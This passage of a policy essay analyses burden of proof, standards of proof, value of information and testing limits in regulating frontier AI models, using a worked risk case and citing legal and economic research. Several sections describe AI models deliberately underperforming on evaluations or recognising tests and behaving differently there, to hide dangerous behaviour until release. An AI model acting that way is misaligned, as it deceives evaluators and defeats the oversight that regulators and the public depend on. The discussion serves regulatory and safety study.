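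## Should the developer have to prove its figure?

An average gives the developer's figure some weight even when little evidence supports it. A regulator could instead restrict the model unless the developer proves that the risk is low enough. In the worked case, the developer would have to prove only that the risk is below the threshold of 1 in 5,000, not that it is as low as its own estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

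### What the burden decides

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, so the party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. Common-law courts decide civil cases on a "preponderance of evidence". A claim meets this standard if the evidence makes it more likely true than not (Demougin and Fluet 2007, *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*).

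Suppose the standard of proof is 75% and exactly one of the two risk figures is correct. If the developer bears the burden of persuasion, the regulator allows the model only when the developer's figure has at least a 75% chance of being correct. If the regulator bears it, the regulator restricts the model only when its own figure has at least a 75% chance, which means the developer's has at most a 25% chance. The burden therefore changes the outcome only when the developer's figure has between a 25% and a 75% chance of being correct. Under a preponderance standard, it changes the outcome only when the two figures are equally likely to be correct.

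The standard of proof should depend on the costs of the two possible errors. Restricting the model lowers the expected cost whenever the regulator's figure has more than a 19% chance of being correct, so the developer should have to show that its own figure is at least 81% likely to be correct. A preponderance standard would be too lax because it would allow a model to pass when the developer's figure had only a 60% chance of being correct, and leaving that model unrestricted would have an expected net cost of $2.1 billion a year. If the standard were 99%, a model would fail even when the developer's figure was 95% likely to be correct, which is too strict because society would give up an expected $1.4 billion a year.

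The same rule can instead put the burden of proof on the regulator, allowing it to restrict any model for which it can show at least a 19% chance of danger. Given the same evidence, the decisions would be identical. The two versions differ in who has to find the evidence and who loses if nobody does.

The burden of proof is tempting to misuse. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes the scholar Gaskins, who called it "the law's response to ignorance". He thought skilful advocates exploit it by arguing that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong. A developer can argue this way when nobody has shown that its model is dangerous, and a regulator can do so when nobody has shown that the model is safe.

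### Why put it on the developer?

People who want developers to bear the burden usually argue that developers know more. Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in the companies that build it. The companies also learn about a new model earlier, and some of what they know is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. But governments usually have better intelligence on attackers. A developer couldn't prove, for example, that no state was planning to attack a power grid. It makes more sense to split the burden, so that the developer has to prove what its model can do and how well the safeguards work, and the government has to support its claims about attackers.

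A second reason is that developers can gather the evidence more cheaply, because they already have the model, the staff and the computers. Doing so still costs money. Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of managing risk to a high standard, which careful companies already pay, from the cost of documenting the work. They think the burden is easier to justify when it falls on a few well-funded companies, as it does with frontier AI. It would be harder to justify for a university that released a small model.

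Developers also profit from release, which gives them a motive to gather the evidence and arguably makes it fair that they pay for it. But most of the benefit of release may go to other people. Suppose the model in the worked case is as safe as its developer thinks, so that releasing it is worth $1.9 billion a year to society, but the developer's own profit would be $200 million. If proof cost $300 million and the model had a commercial life of one year, the developer would abandon it, and society would lose far more than the proof would have cost. A regulator could avoid some of these losses by paying for part of the testing, or by accepting evidence that another developer has already produced about a similar model.

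The last premise is that when the evidence is inconclusive, mistakenly restricting a model is safer than mistakenly allowing it. This holds in the worked case, by about four to one, but it might not hold for a model that defenders urgently needed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom. That also counts against the premise, though less when the state restricts a company that wants to sell a product to millions of people than when it restricts an individual.

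None of these premises answers the objection that an official who bears no burden of proof can always say the evidence isn't convincing enough. In June, Anthropic had to satisfy the government without knowing what would satisfy it. A developer can only meet a standard it can read in advance, and writing one is difficult because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. If the developer bears the burden, the regulator should at least have to publish the standard and explain which part of it the developer failed to meet.

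### If the regulator assumes the worst

Economists have a theory of why the burden of proof draws out evidence. Suppose four developers have models that carry risks of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. Each can prove its figure or keep quiet, but cannot fake a proof. The average risk is about 1 in 6,500. If all four kept quiet and the regulator assumed that each model carried the average risk, it would approve all four, including the dangerous one.

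A regulator that assumed the worst would treat silence as a risk of 1 in 2,000 and restrict the model. The three developers with safe enough models would then prove their figures, and only the developer of the dangerous model would stay silent. Economists call this process "unravelling". In general, the developer with the best evidence comes forward first, which makes the others' silence look worse and gives the next developer a reason to speak. The decision maker ends up well informed without investigating.

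Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a decision maker can rely on information from parties with a stake in the decision. A decision maker who understands the parties' motives and knows which facts matter may need to hear from only one of them. Without that knowledge, the decision maker may be misled even when several parties compete to inform them, although competition helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An AI regulator therefore has to know enough to ask for the right tests. A regulator that has never thought of a danger won't notice that the developer has said nothing about it.

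Unravelling also needs evidence that is hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) notes that interested parties can often misreport at a reasonable cost. A developer could mislead the regulator without forging anything, by running a real test with poor prompts or too little computing time and then truthfully reporting that the model failed.

The process also fails if the regulator cannot tell whether the developer has any evidence to withhold. Shin (1994) writes in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* that the unravelling argument then "has no force". Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and knows of a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20%. Developers publish passes and withhold failures. If there was a 95% chance that the developer had run the test, its silence should raise the regulator's estimate to 38%, well above the 19%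 at which the regulator should restrict the model. If there was only a 20% chance, silence should raise the estimate to less than 12%, and the regulator would not restrict the model. A developer could therefore do better by not running the test, or by appearing not to have run it. A regulator can prevent this by requiring particular tests and a record of every test run.

Demougin and Fluet extend this reasoning to who should bear the burden of proof. In their model, a patient sues a doctor for negligence. Both have the basic facts, and each may also have a second file that could settle the matter. Demougin and Fluet call the basic facts "mixed" if the second file could change the verdict. The burden matters only when the facts are mixed, and it should then tend to fall on whichever side is more likely to have the file.

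In Demougin and Fluet's numerical example, nobody produces the file, and the basic facts alone slightly favour the doctor, with odds of negligence of 0.90 to 1. If the doctor had an 80% chance of having the file and the patient 60%, the odds rise to 1.15 to 1 and the doctor should lose. If the chances are reversed, the odds fall to 0.65 to 1 and the doctor should win. The argument applies well to a developer that has spent months with a model an agency has had for a week. But Demougin and Fluet wanted to make doctors take care, and they assumed that a wrong verdict didn't in itself matter to society, whereas it would matter a great deal if a regulator wrongly allowed a dangerous model.

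They also found that the way courts treat silence can sustain itself. If courts hold silence against doctors, careful doctors come forward with evidence, so silence is a bad sign, whereas if courts don't, nobody comes forward and silence means very little. Both patterns are stable, though one may produce much better behaviour. A judge can move the parties to the better one by announcing, before they finish presenting evidence, who will lose if nobody adds anything. An AI regulator could do the same by sending the developer a draft decision that names the missing evidence.

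Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. Shin finds that hearing the parties still works better, because the arbitrator can learn more from an inconclusive contest by placing the burden of proof well. This is a reason for a regulator not to rely only on its own laboratory, however good. But the result depends on both parties having a case to make, and when a regulator reviews a model, often only the developer has one.

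A developer may investigate more because it sincerely disagrees with the regulator. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, partly to persuade the decision maker, but the less of it the adviser reveals. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, is more optimistic about disclosure. If the decision maker is as sceptical as possible, it learns everything the adviser discovers, even when the adviser investigates in secret. The adviser also gains from being able to make more claims that others can verify, so developers facing a sceptical regulator would have a reason to pay for evidence that outsiders can check.

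### Safety cases and declared assumptions

The best-known way to ask AI developers for proof is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues describe its four parts. The scope sets out the system and its conditions of use, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production.

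Safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics of the older system complained that companies followed design rules without thinking about whether their plants were safe. A company with a safety case can choose its own methods, which suits a technology that changes faster than officials can write rules. But reviewers have to use much more judgement. Weak cases may pass, outsiders may not see the full document, and officials may come to depend on the industry to tell them what good practice is. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

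Buhl and colleagues' sample objective sets a demanding standard, under which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer in the worked case would fail this standard even if everyone accepted its figure, which is a hundred times that threshold.

Their sample argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. It rests on tests, and a test supports the conclusion only if several other things are true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want the law to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, they name three:

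- the evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones;
- the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

They list seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs appear long enough before the danger for somebody to notice them and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts who understand what an attacker would need. They are much more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might find a method nobody had considered or deliberately do badly on the tests. They propose that development of high-risk systems should stop unless experts judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Since they also believe that developers cannot currently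 justify many of the assumptions, their rule would probably stop most frontier development now.

Whether that is right depends on the standard. If three assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, there would be an 86% chance that all three were true, which is above the 81% that the worked case requires. With ten such assumptions, the chance falls to 60%. But if an assumption is false, the tests have failed to establish safety, and the model may still be safe. A regulator that treated every doubtful assumption as a danger would therefore restrict too much. The proposal is more persuasive as a way to make developers show what their conclusions depend on than as an automatic trigger for a halt.

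Failing to prove safety can have milder consequences. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, with stronger protections than any earlier model. Its policy at the time required these protections if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that level. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" and applied them as a precaution. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

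Anthropic had in effect placed the burden of proof on itself, and failing to meet it meant adding security and stricter filters instead of cancelling the release. That milder consequence makes a strict standard of proof much easier to defend. Suppose that extra safeguards in the worked case would cost $100 million a year and remove 90% of the risk. They would be worth adding at any risk above 1 in 90,000. That is barely higher than the developer's own estimate, so almost any doubt about the estimate would justify them. A regulator could therefore demand stronger proof before waiving such safeguards than before allowing the release.

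### A licence that only safe developers want

Reviewing arguments takes expertise that regulators may not have. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that would lead developers with unsafe models to stay out of the market. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much a developer may earn, up to a cap, according to how its model does on the regulator's tests.

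The simplest such licence lets a developer earn the cap if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. One of the paper's experiments uses a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. With those values, if models that break the rules pass the test no more than 6% of the time (15 / 250), their developers can't expect to recover the fee and will stay out. The menu must also offer any developer whose model complies at least one licence that it expects to profit from. The null hypothesis is that the model breaks the rules, and the developer bets the fee that the evidence will refute this.

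Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of licences can keep out every violator and admit everyone else if and only if two conditions hold: any random mixture of failing models also fails, and models exactly on the limit count as failing. In mathematical terms, the set of failing results must be convex and closed.

Suppose a model must give harmful answers to fewer than 10% of dangerous biology requests and fewer than 10% of dangerous hacking requests. One of a developer's models has rates of 2% and 16%, and another has 16% and 2%, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined service has rates of 9% and 9% and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator could stop this by failing every such mixture, but it would then also exclude an honest developer with a single model at 9% and 9%, because the test results would look the same.

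Checklists typically have this flaw, because failing any one item means failing the whole checklist. A limit on total risk avoids it, because total risk is a single average. A regulator would meet the condition by comparing the total probability of catastrophe with one threshold, as in the worked case, but generally not by setting separate limits for biology, hacking and loss of control.

The scheme has a larger problem with catastrophes. It assumes that developers care about expected profit and know whether their models comply. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its model was safe would pay the fee and enter. The experiments covered bird recognition and the equal treatment of two groups of people, where test results reveal violations fairly quickly. For a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, a licence can adjust the developer's earnings only by relying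 on tests that stand in for the catastrophe.

### How many trials would proof take?

The hardest objection to placing the burden on developers is that nobody can prove by testing that a rare event won't happen. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

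(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with one failure.

A very safe model may still fail such a test. The table shows the chance that a model with a true risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 completes the test without a failure.

| Risk to rule out | Trials needed | Chance that the model passes |
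|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | practically zero |

If the regulator asked the developer in the worked case to prove its own figure, the developer would probably fail even if the figure were exactly right. To have a 90% chance of passing, its model would need a true risk of about 1 in 2.8 million. It would be much fairer to ask the developer to prove only that the risk is below the threshold.

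Even 300,000 automated tests are feasible for a language model, but finding relevant trials is difficult. The risk in the worked case is a probability per year, so a direct trial would be a year of real use with real attackers. A test in which an evaluator spends an afternoon trying to get past a filter does not measure that probability directly.

If two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can never show which is true. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make this point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. The same problem can arise in safety testing, where a model might behave well because it is safe or because it recognises tests, a worry METR raised about Opus 4.6. If a model could always recognise tests, a million clean results would be just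 as likely under either explanation. Telling the two apart takes a different kind of evidence, such as from examining the model's internal workings. Until someone has that evidence, Mukundan and colleagues would permit only uses that are justified whichever explanation is true.

### Ways around the limit

One reply is that a developer need not test a model against 300,000 attempted attacks if it can show that the model fails at much easier tasks that every attack would require. This argument works well only for weak models. Both sides in the Fable 5 dispute thought the model was dangerous without safeguards, so the argument could not have covered its hacking abilities. The developer of such a model has to prove that the safeguards work, which again requires counting failures.

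Another reply is to break the risk into steps and put an upper limit on each. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is at most 1 in 10 each year, and an attack that gets past the safeguards has at most a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the whole risk below 1 in 100,000, the safeguards need a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 trials to show instead of 300,000. To keep it below the threshold of 1 in 5,000, they need a failure rate below 1 in 50, which takes 150 trials.

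A regulator should be suspicious of such a large reduction, because it depends on two estimates that nobody has tested. If a serious attack were certain every year, it would take 1,500 trials rather than 150. The trials must also represent the attackers who matter, and a random sample of evaluators is very different from a skilled group that keeps trying until something works.

Estimating the failure rate of each layer of safeguards separately and multiplying the results is riskier still. If two filters each failed about once in 32 attempts, and their failures were independent, together they would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and testing each would take only about 95 trials. But a trick that defeats one filter often defeats the other. If one in ten of the attacks that passed the first filter also passed the second, the combined failure rate would be 1 in 320. The regulator should therefore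 ask for trials of the whole system as well as of its parts.

Statistical tools can also estimate small probabilities by extrapolating. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a scheme for certifying AI systems in which a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and a statistical tool estimates the actual one. The tool makes small random changes to an input and records how close the system comes to each error. It then fits a bell curve to these measurements and uses the curve to estimate the chance of an actual failure. On small networks with known exact answers, the estimates differed from the true values by less than 1%.

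The method needs far fewer trials because it uses a curve to estimate how likely unobserved results are, so its answer depends heavily on the curve's shape. Under a bell curve, a result five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million trials. Under a common curve with fatter tails (Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), it occurs about once in 1,500. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption doesn't always hold. They also treat failures as random accidents and exclude deliberate attacks, which are much of what an AI regulator worries about. The method would suit an automatic braking system much better than a model that criminals are trying to misuse.

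The remaining option is to accept weaker proof. In the worked case this is a smaller concession than it seems, because the regulator only has to choose between two figures. If both figures start out equally likely, 3,000 relevant trials without a failure would reduce the chance that the regulator's figure is correct to about 5%, far below 19%. If no obtainable evidence could reduce it even that far, the burden of proof would amount to a ban, and the regulator should say so openly. The regulator can check any proposed standard by asking whether a model as safe as the developer believes would have a good chance of meeting it.

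### Nuclear plants and benzene

American law has placed the burden on both sides. A company has to satisfy the regulator before it gets a licence to build or run a nuclear plant. In hearings before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the company bears the burden of persuasion, although an outside group that objects on a particular ground must first produce some evidence for its objection.

The Supreme Court took the opposite approach to workplace chemicals in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1, presuming that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that the agency first had to show that exposure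 at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

Stevens did not require certainty or an exact probability, and the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from breathing benzene fumes significant, and that a 1 in a billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not. He was describing the risk to one exposed person, so his numbers don't apply to a catastrophe that could kill millions. In dissent, Justice Marshall objected that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

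The two approaches differ partly because of what the law already permits. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, so the applicant is the one asking for a change. Factories were already using benzene lawfully, and the agency wanted to change that. An AI developer seeking approval before release resembles the reactor applicant. Fable 5 was already on the market when the government acted against it, so its situation was closer to the benzene case.

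If both sides have produced plenty of evidence, it may not matter much who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the regulator's figure in the worked case is correct. Under a preponderance standard, the model passes whoever bears the burden, since the developer is more likely to be right. Yet allowing the model has an expected cost of about $4.1 billion a year, twice the cost of restricting it, so a legislature that put the burden on developers but kept the preponderance standard would still get this case wrong. The burden matters more when nobody has done the work, as the two precedents show. An untested reactor gets no licence, while an untested chemical stays in use.

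A regulator could combine them by bearing a light initial burden itself. The Leiden thesis *Shifting the Burden of Evidence* describes a similar approach in investor-state tribunals, which hear disputes between foreign companies and governments. Once the party with the initial burden has presented enough evidence to support its claim on the face of it, the other side has to answer. An AI regulator might have to show that a model has crossed a published level of dangerous ability, or that someone has broken its safeguards. The developer would then have to prove that the remaining risk was below the threshold. Universities and small companies with harmless models would not have to prove anything. In June, the Commerce Department would have had to show Anthropic its evidence about the bypass, and Anthropic would then have had to prove that the same method unlocked nothing worse.

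## When should the regulator ask for more evidence first?

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. But the regulator can often postpone its decision while someone runs another test or examines the safeguards more closely. Delay has drawbacks, so the regulator needs to know how much the new evidence would improve its decision.

### What an answer is worth

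The value of information is how much having it lowers the expected cost. If each figure in the worked case is equally likely to be right, a regulator that doesn't know which one is right would restrict the model, because restricting it costs $2 billion a year and not restricting it has an expected cost of $5.05 billion a year.

Suppose the regulator could learn which figure is right before deciding. Half the time it would learn that its own figure is right and restrict the model, at a cost of $2 billion a year. The other half it would learn that the developer's figure is right and allow the model, with an expected loss of $0.1 billion a year. The average is $1.05 billion, compared with $2 billion if it restricts the model without finding out, so this information is worth up to $0.95 billion a year.

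The value of finding out whether the regulator's figure is right depends on *w*, the chance that it is. If *w* is above 19%, the regulator would otherwise restrict the model, so the answer is worth (1 − *w*) × $1.9 billion because it prevents needless restrictions. If *w* is below 19%, the regulator would otherwise allow the model, so the answer is worth *w* × $8 billion because it prevents false approvals. The value peaks at about $1.54 billion when *w* is 19%, and falls to $95 million when *w* is 95%.

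These amounts are upper limits because they assume a perfect answer. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this limit from the value of a specific study, which is worth running only if its value exceeds its cost. The table gives the value of several tests in the worked case, starting from equal odds.

| Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Value per year |
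|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | $950 million |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | $455 million |
| 85% | 15% | 15% | $208 million |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | nothing |
| 50% | 1% | 2% | $435 million |

A test that is right 80% of the time is useless here, because the chance of danger is still 20% after a pass and the regulator would restrict the model anyway. The last test fails half of all safe models, but it is almost as useful as the one that is right 90% of the time because dangerous models hardly ever pass it. When approving a dangerous model does more harm than restricting a safe one, a regulator should prefer tests that dangerous models rarely pass.

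*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing AI projects, likewise requires every value to refer to a particular experiment. A "shadow run", for example, reveals a system's errors but not its benefits, so it is worth nothing to someone who is unsure only about the benefits.

Delay reduces all these values. If the model has a commercial life of one year and the test takes three months, the regulator can use the result for only nine months, and the value of the $455 million test falls to about $340 million. Holding the model back during the test costs nothing extra in this case, because the regulator would have restricted it anyway. If *w* were 10%, the regulator would otherwise have allowed the model, and holding it back would cost about $76 million a month. A test that took longer than about five and a half months would then not be worth that cost,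 even if its result were perfectly accurate.

### Finding the question that matters

Two risk figures usually differ for several reasons, some of which are more useful to investigate than others. A common shortcut is to vary each assumption in turn and see which one moves the estimate most. Jackson and colleagues note that this measures something slightly different from value of information. Changing an assumption can move a risk figure a long way without taking it across the threshold.

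In the earlier version of the case, the regulator put the yearly chance of a serious attempt and the chance that the safeguards fail at 1 in 10 each, and the developer put them at 1 in 100 each. Both thought an attack that got past the safeguards had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. If each side is equally likely to be right on each question, and the two questions are unrelated, the regulator restricts the model.

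Learning the true failure rate of the safeguards would save an expected $725 million a year, about three-quarters of the $975 million expected from also learning what attackers will attempt. Learning only what attackers will attempt would save the same $725 million, but nobody can run a trial of what criminals will do next year, whereas evaluators can attack a set of safeguards in a few weeks.

The order in which the regulator investigates the questions also matters. Suppose intelligence agencies had already established that the chance of a serious attempt is only 1 in 100 each year. Even with the regulator's view of the safeguards, the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, and the model would pass. Testing the safeguards would not help with this decision, however much the two sides still disagreed about them.

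### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Either side can easily explain away a result that surprises it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, would have evaluators state which decisions a test informs and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as releasing the model or adding safeguards. Before the test, the regulator and the developer could also each write down the probability they would give after each possible result. If the regulator's probability would stay above 19% even after the best result, there is no reason to run the test.

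Scientists have tried something similar in "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the projects harder than ordinary research, largely because agreeing on methods took so long, but thought the results were better. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One team discovered that one of its own analytical choices had caused part of the conflict. All 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the study probably overstates the method's success.

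A developer and a regulator can also agree on a test that misses their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test for which every theory can make a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of the dispute. Similarly, a developer and a regulator might choose a multiple-choice biology exam because neither objects to it, when they disagree about whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

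Some disagreements have no good short-term test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* project, 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. Most of the questions would have answers by 2030, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their views. A dispute about one model's safeguards over one year should be much easier to test, but the regulator should check that a good test exists before it delays a decision.

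A written agreement between the regulator and the developer could therefore state:

- the assumption that accounts for most of the gap;
- the test, who will run it, and who will judge the result;
- the results that would lead the regulator to allow or restrict the model;
- the date on which the regulator will decide, even if the result is unclear;
- what the developer may do with the model until then.

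If the two sides can't agree on a test, the regulator can choose one itself and publish its reasons. Otherwise a developer that benefits from delay could get it by refusing every proposed test.

### What happens to the model in the meantime?

If the interim arrangement doesn't affect what the regulator learns, the regulator should treat the model as it would if no test were coming. At equal odds, it should hold the model back. The table compares the expected cost of four arrangements over a three-month test, assuming that risk and benefit both rise in proportion to access.

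| Arrangement | Expected cost over three months |
|---|---|
| Hold the model back | $500 million |
| Release it to 5% of users | $538 million |
| Release it fully, with no useful warning of trouble | $1.26 billion |
| Release it fully, with monitoring that prevents 70% of the expected loss | $379 million |

Limited release costs only $38 million more than holding the model back, so it is worth doing if it provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Full release is cheaper than holding the model back only if monitoring would prevent more than about 60% of the expected loss.

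Monitoring can do that only if the developer can withdraw the model and the first signs of danger appear before the catastrophe. Anthropic was able to shut off Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's letter because customers used the model through the company's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's files can never recall them, so monitoring could reveal the danger but not remove it. The regulator should finish its tests before that kind of release. Holding a model back can also cause irreversible harm, if defenders needed it to repair systems that attackers then damage.

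Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model products that a company tests before launch and an agency can withdraw afterwards. They find that approval should be more lenient when society would gain much more from a good product than its maker would, because the maker would otherwise give up on testing too soon. For COVID-19 vaccines, for example, they favour earlier approval and a quick move to learning from use. But they assume that a bad product does harm steadily while it is on sale, so prompt withdrawal avoids most of the damage. That assumption fits much better for an AI model that helps with many small frauds than for one that might help cause a single pandemic.

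An interim release also raises the question of whether the regulator may later reopen its decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clearer only after they begin, when they are costly to undo. They analyze when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. Such a promise would be reckless for an AI model, since someone may find a new jailbreak at any time. A regulator could still give customers some certainty by promising to reopen an approval only for listed reasons.

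### Who should decide when to stop?

The developer usually pays for the research, and the regulator decides whether it is enough. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines what happens when these powers are divided differently. In the model, a company's product is either good or bad, and the company and the agency start with the same belief about which. The company profits from approval either way, but the agency gains only if the product is good. Evidence arrives gradually, both sides see it, and the company can give up at any time.

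Suppose first that the developer may ask for approval only once, and the regulator must then say yes or no. The developer stops its research as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. In the worked case, this is when the developer's figure has an 81% chance of being right. At that point the regulator does no better by approving than by refusing, so it has gained almost nothing from the research.

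If the agency can instead keep asking for more evidence, it will always demand a higher standard, because it wants the information and doesn't pay for it. The agency may not notice that a higher standard also leads companies to abandon some good products. They have less chance of meeting it, so they give up sooner when early results are poor.

The agency does better by announcing a standard before the research starts and keeping to it. Henry and Ottaviani prove that its best choice is lower than the standard it would otherwise end up demanding, and that the company gains too. Suppose a developer that has to reach 95% would give up if the chance that its figure is right fell to 35%, but would persist down to 22% if it only had to reach 90%. Research cannot be expected to move an honest estimate up or down on average, so the chance of reaching the standard from an even start is

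(0.50 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 25%

in the first case and 41% in the second. The expected gain over simply restricting the model, before counting the cost of research, is about $350 million a year with the higher standard and $375 million with the lower one. These giving-up points are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator can learn more by demanding less.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that letting the company ask only once is best for society when research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough. This is partly because the agency in their model ignores the company's profits and so demands too much evidence. A regulator that counted everyone's gains and losses would have less reason to give up its power to set the standard, and might even set a stricter one to discourage expensive tests of unpromising products.

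The model assumes that approval is final and the evidence is truthful. It also assumes that both parties start with the same belief, which is not true of a developer and a regulator in dispute. The case for a fixed standard probably holds even if these assumptions fail, but a regulator should say which discoveries, such as a new way around the safeguards, would let it ask for more evidence.

### Requests and promises without end

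A regulator can block a model without ever refusing it by always asking for one more study. Each request may look reasonable, and the developer has no refusal to appeal. If the model in the worked case is safe, each extra month costs society about $158 million, and twelve one-month requests would use up the model's commercial life.

Officials may ask for too much evidence without meaning to. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find that a regulator that cares more about consumers than about companies' profits tends to investigate too much. When the expected harm is small or moderate, they would limit the regulator's budget for investigations. When the expected harm is large, they would give the regulator ample resources and the power to ban a product without proof of harm. Catastrophic AI risk belongs in the second group, so a tight budget would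 be the wrong way to prevent excessive investigation. A better way is to require the regulator to state, with each request for evidence, what result would change its decision.

Developers can also delay evidence until it is no longer useful. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the follow-up research that drug companies promised when US regulators approved their new drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments, or 31%. An AI developer that promised a study within a year might have replaced the model by the time the study was due. Developers would not benefit from stalling if the regulator gave them a temporary approval that lapsed unless the evidence arrived.

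Deadlines, whether set by statute or by the regulator, need a rule for what happens when they pass. Automatic approval would reward a developer for answering slowly, and automatic refusal would let the regulator block approval by doing nothing. It is better to require the regulator to decide on the evidence it has, and to pause the deadline while it is waiting for the developer to answer.

### Models that recognise the test

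More testing helps only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models are increasingly likely to recognize some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

A good test can become worthless if dangerous models recognise it even occasionally. For the test that 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass, this happens if dangerous models recognise it more than about 13% of the time and pass whenever they do. A pass then no longer brings the chance of danger below 19%. If dangerous models recognised the test half the time and the regulator, unaware of this, still trusted every pass, the average cost would be about $1.3 billion a year higher than if it restricted models without any test.

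*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a model that may be misaligned. In a well-designed test, the model cannot tell whether it is being tested or used, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. A model that meant to misbehave after release would therefore risk exposing itself in the test. Such tests are less likely to catch rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved at random on one task in a million would pass a test of a thousand tasks 99.9% of the time.

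If the regulator suspects that a model recognises when it is being tested, more tests of the same kind can't settle the question. The regulator could instead ask for evidence about the model's internal workings and for trials of the safeguards using a model that evaluators have deliberately trained to misbehave.

### How much testing is too much?

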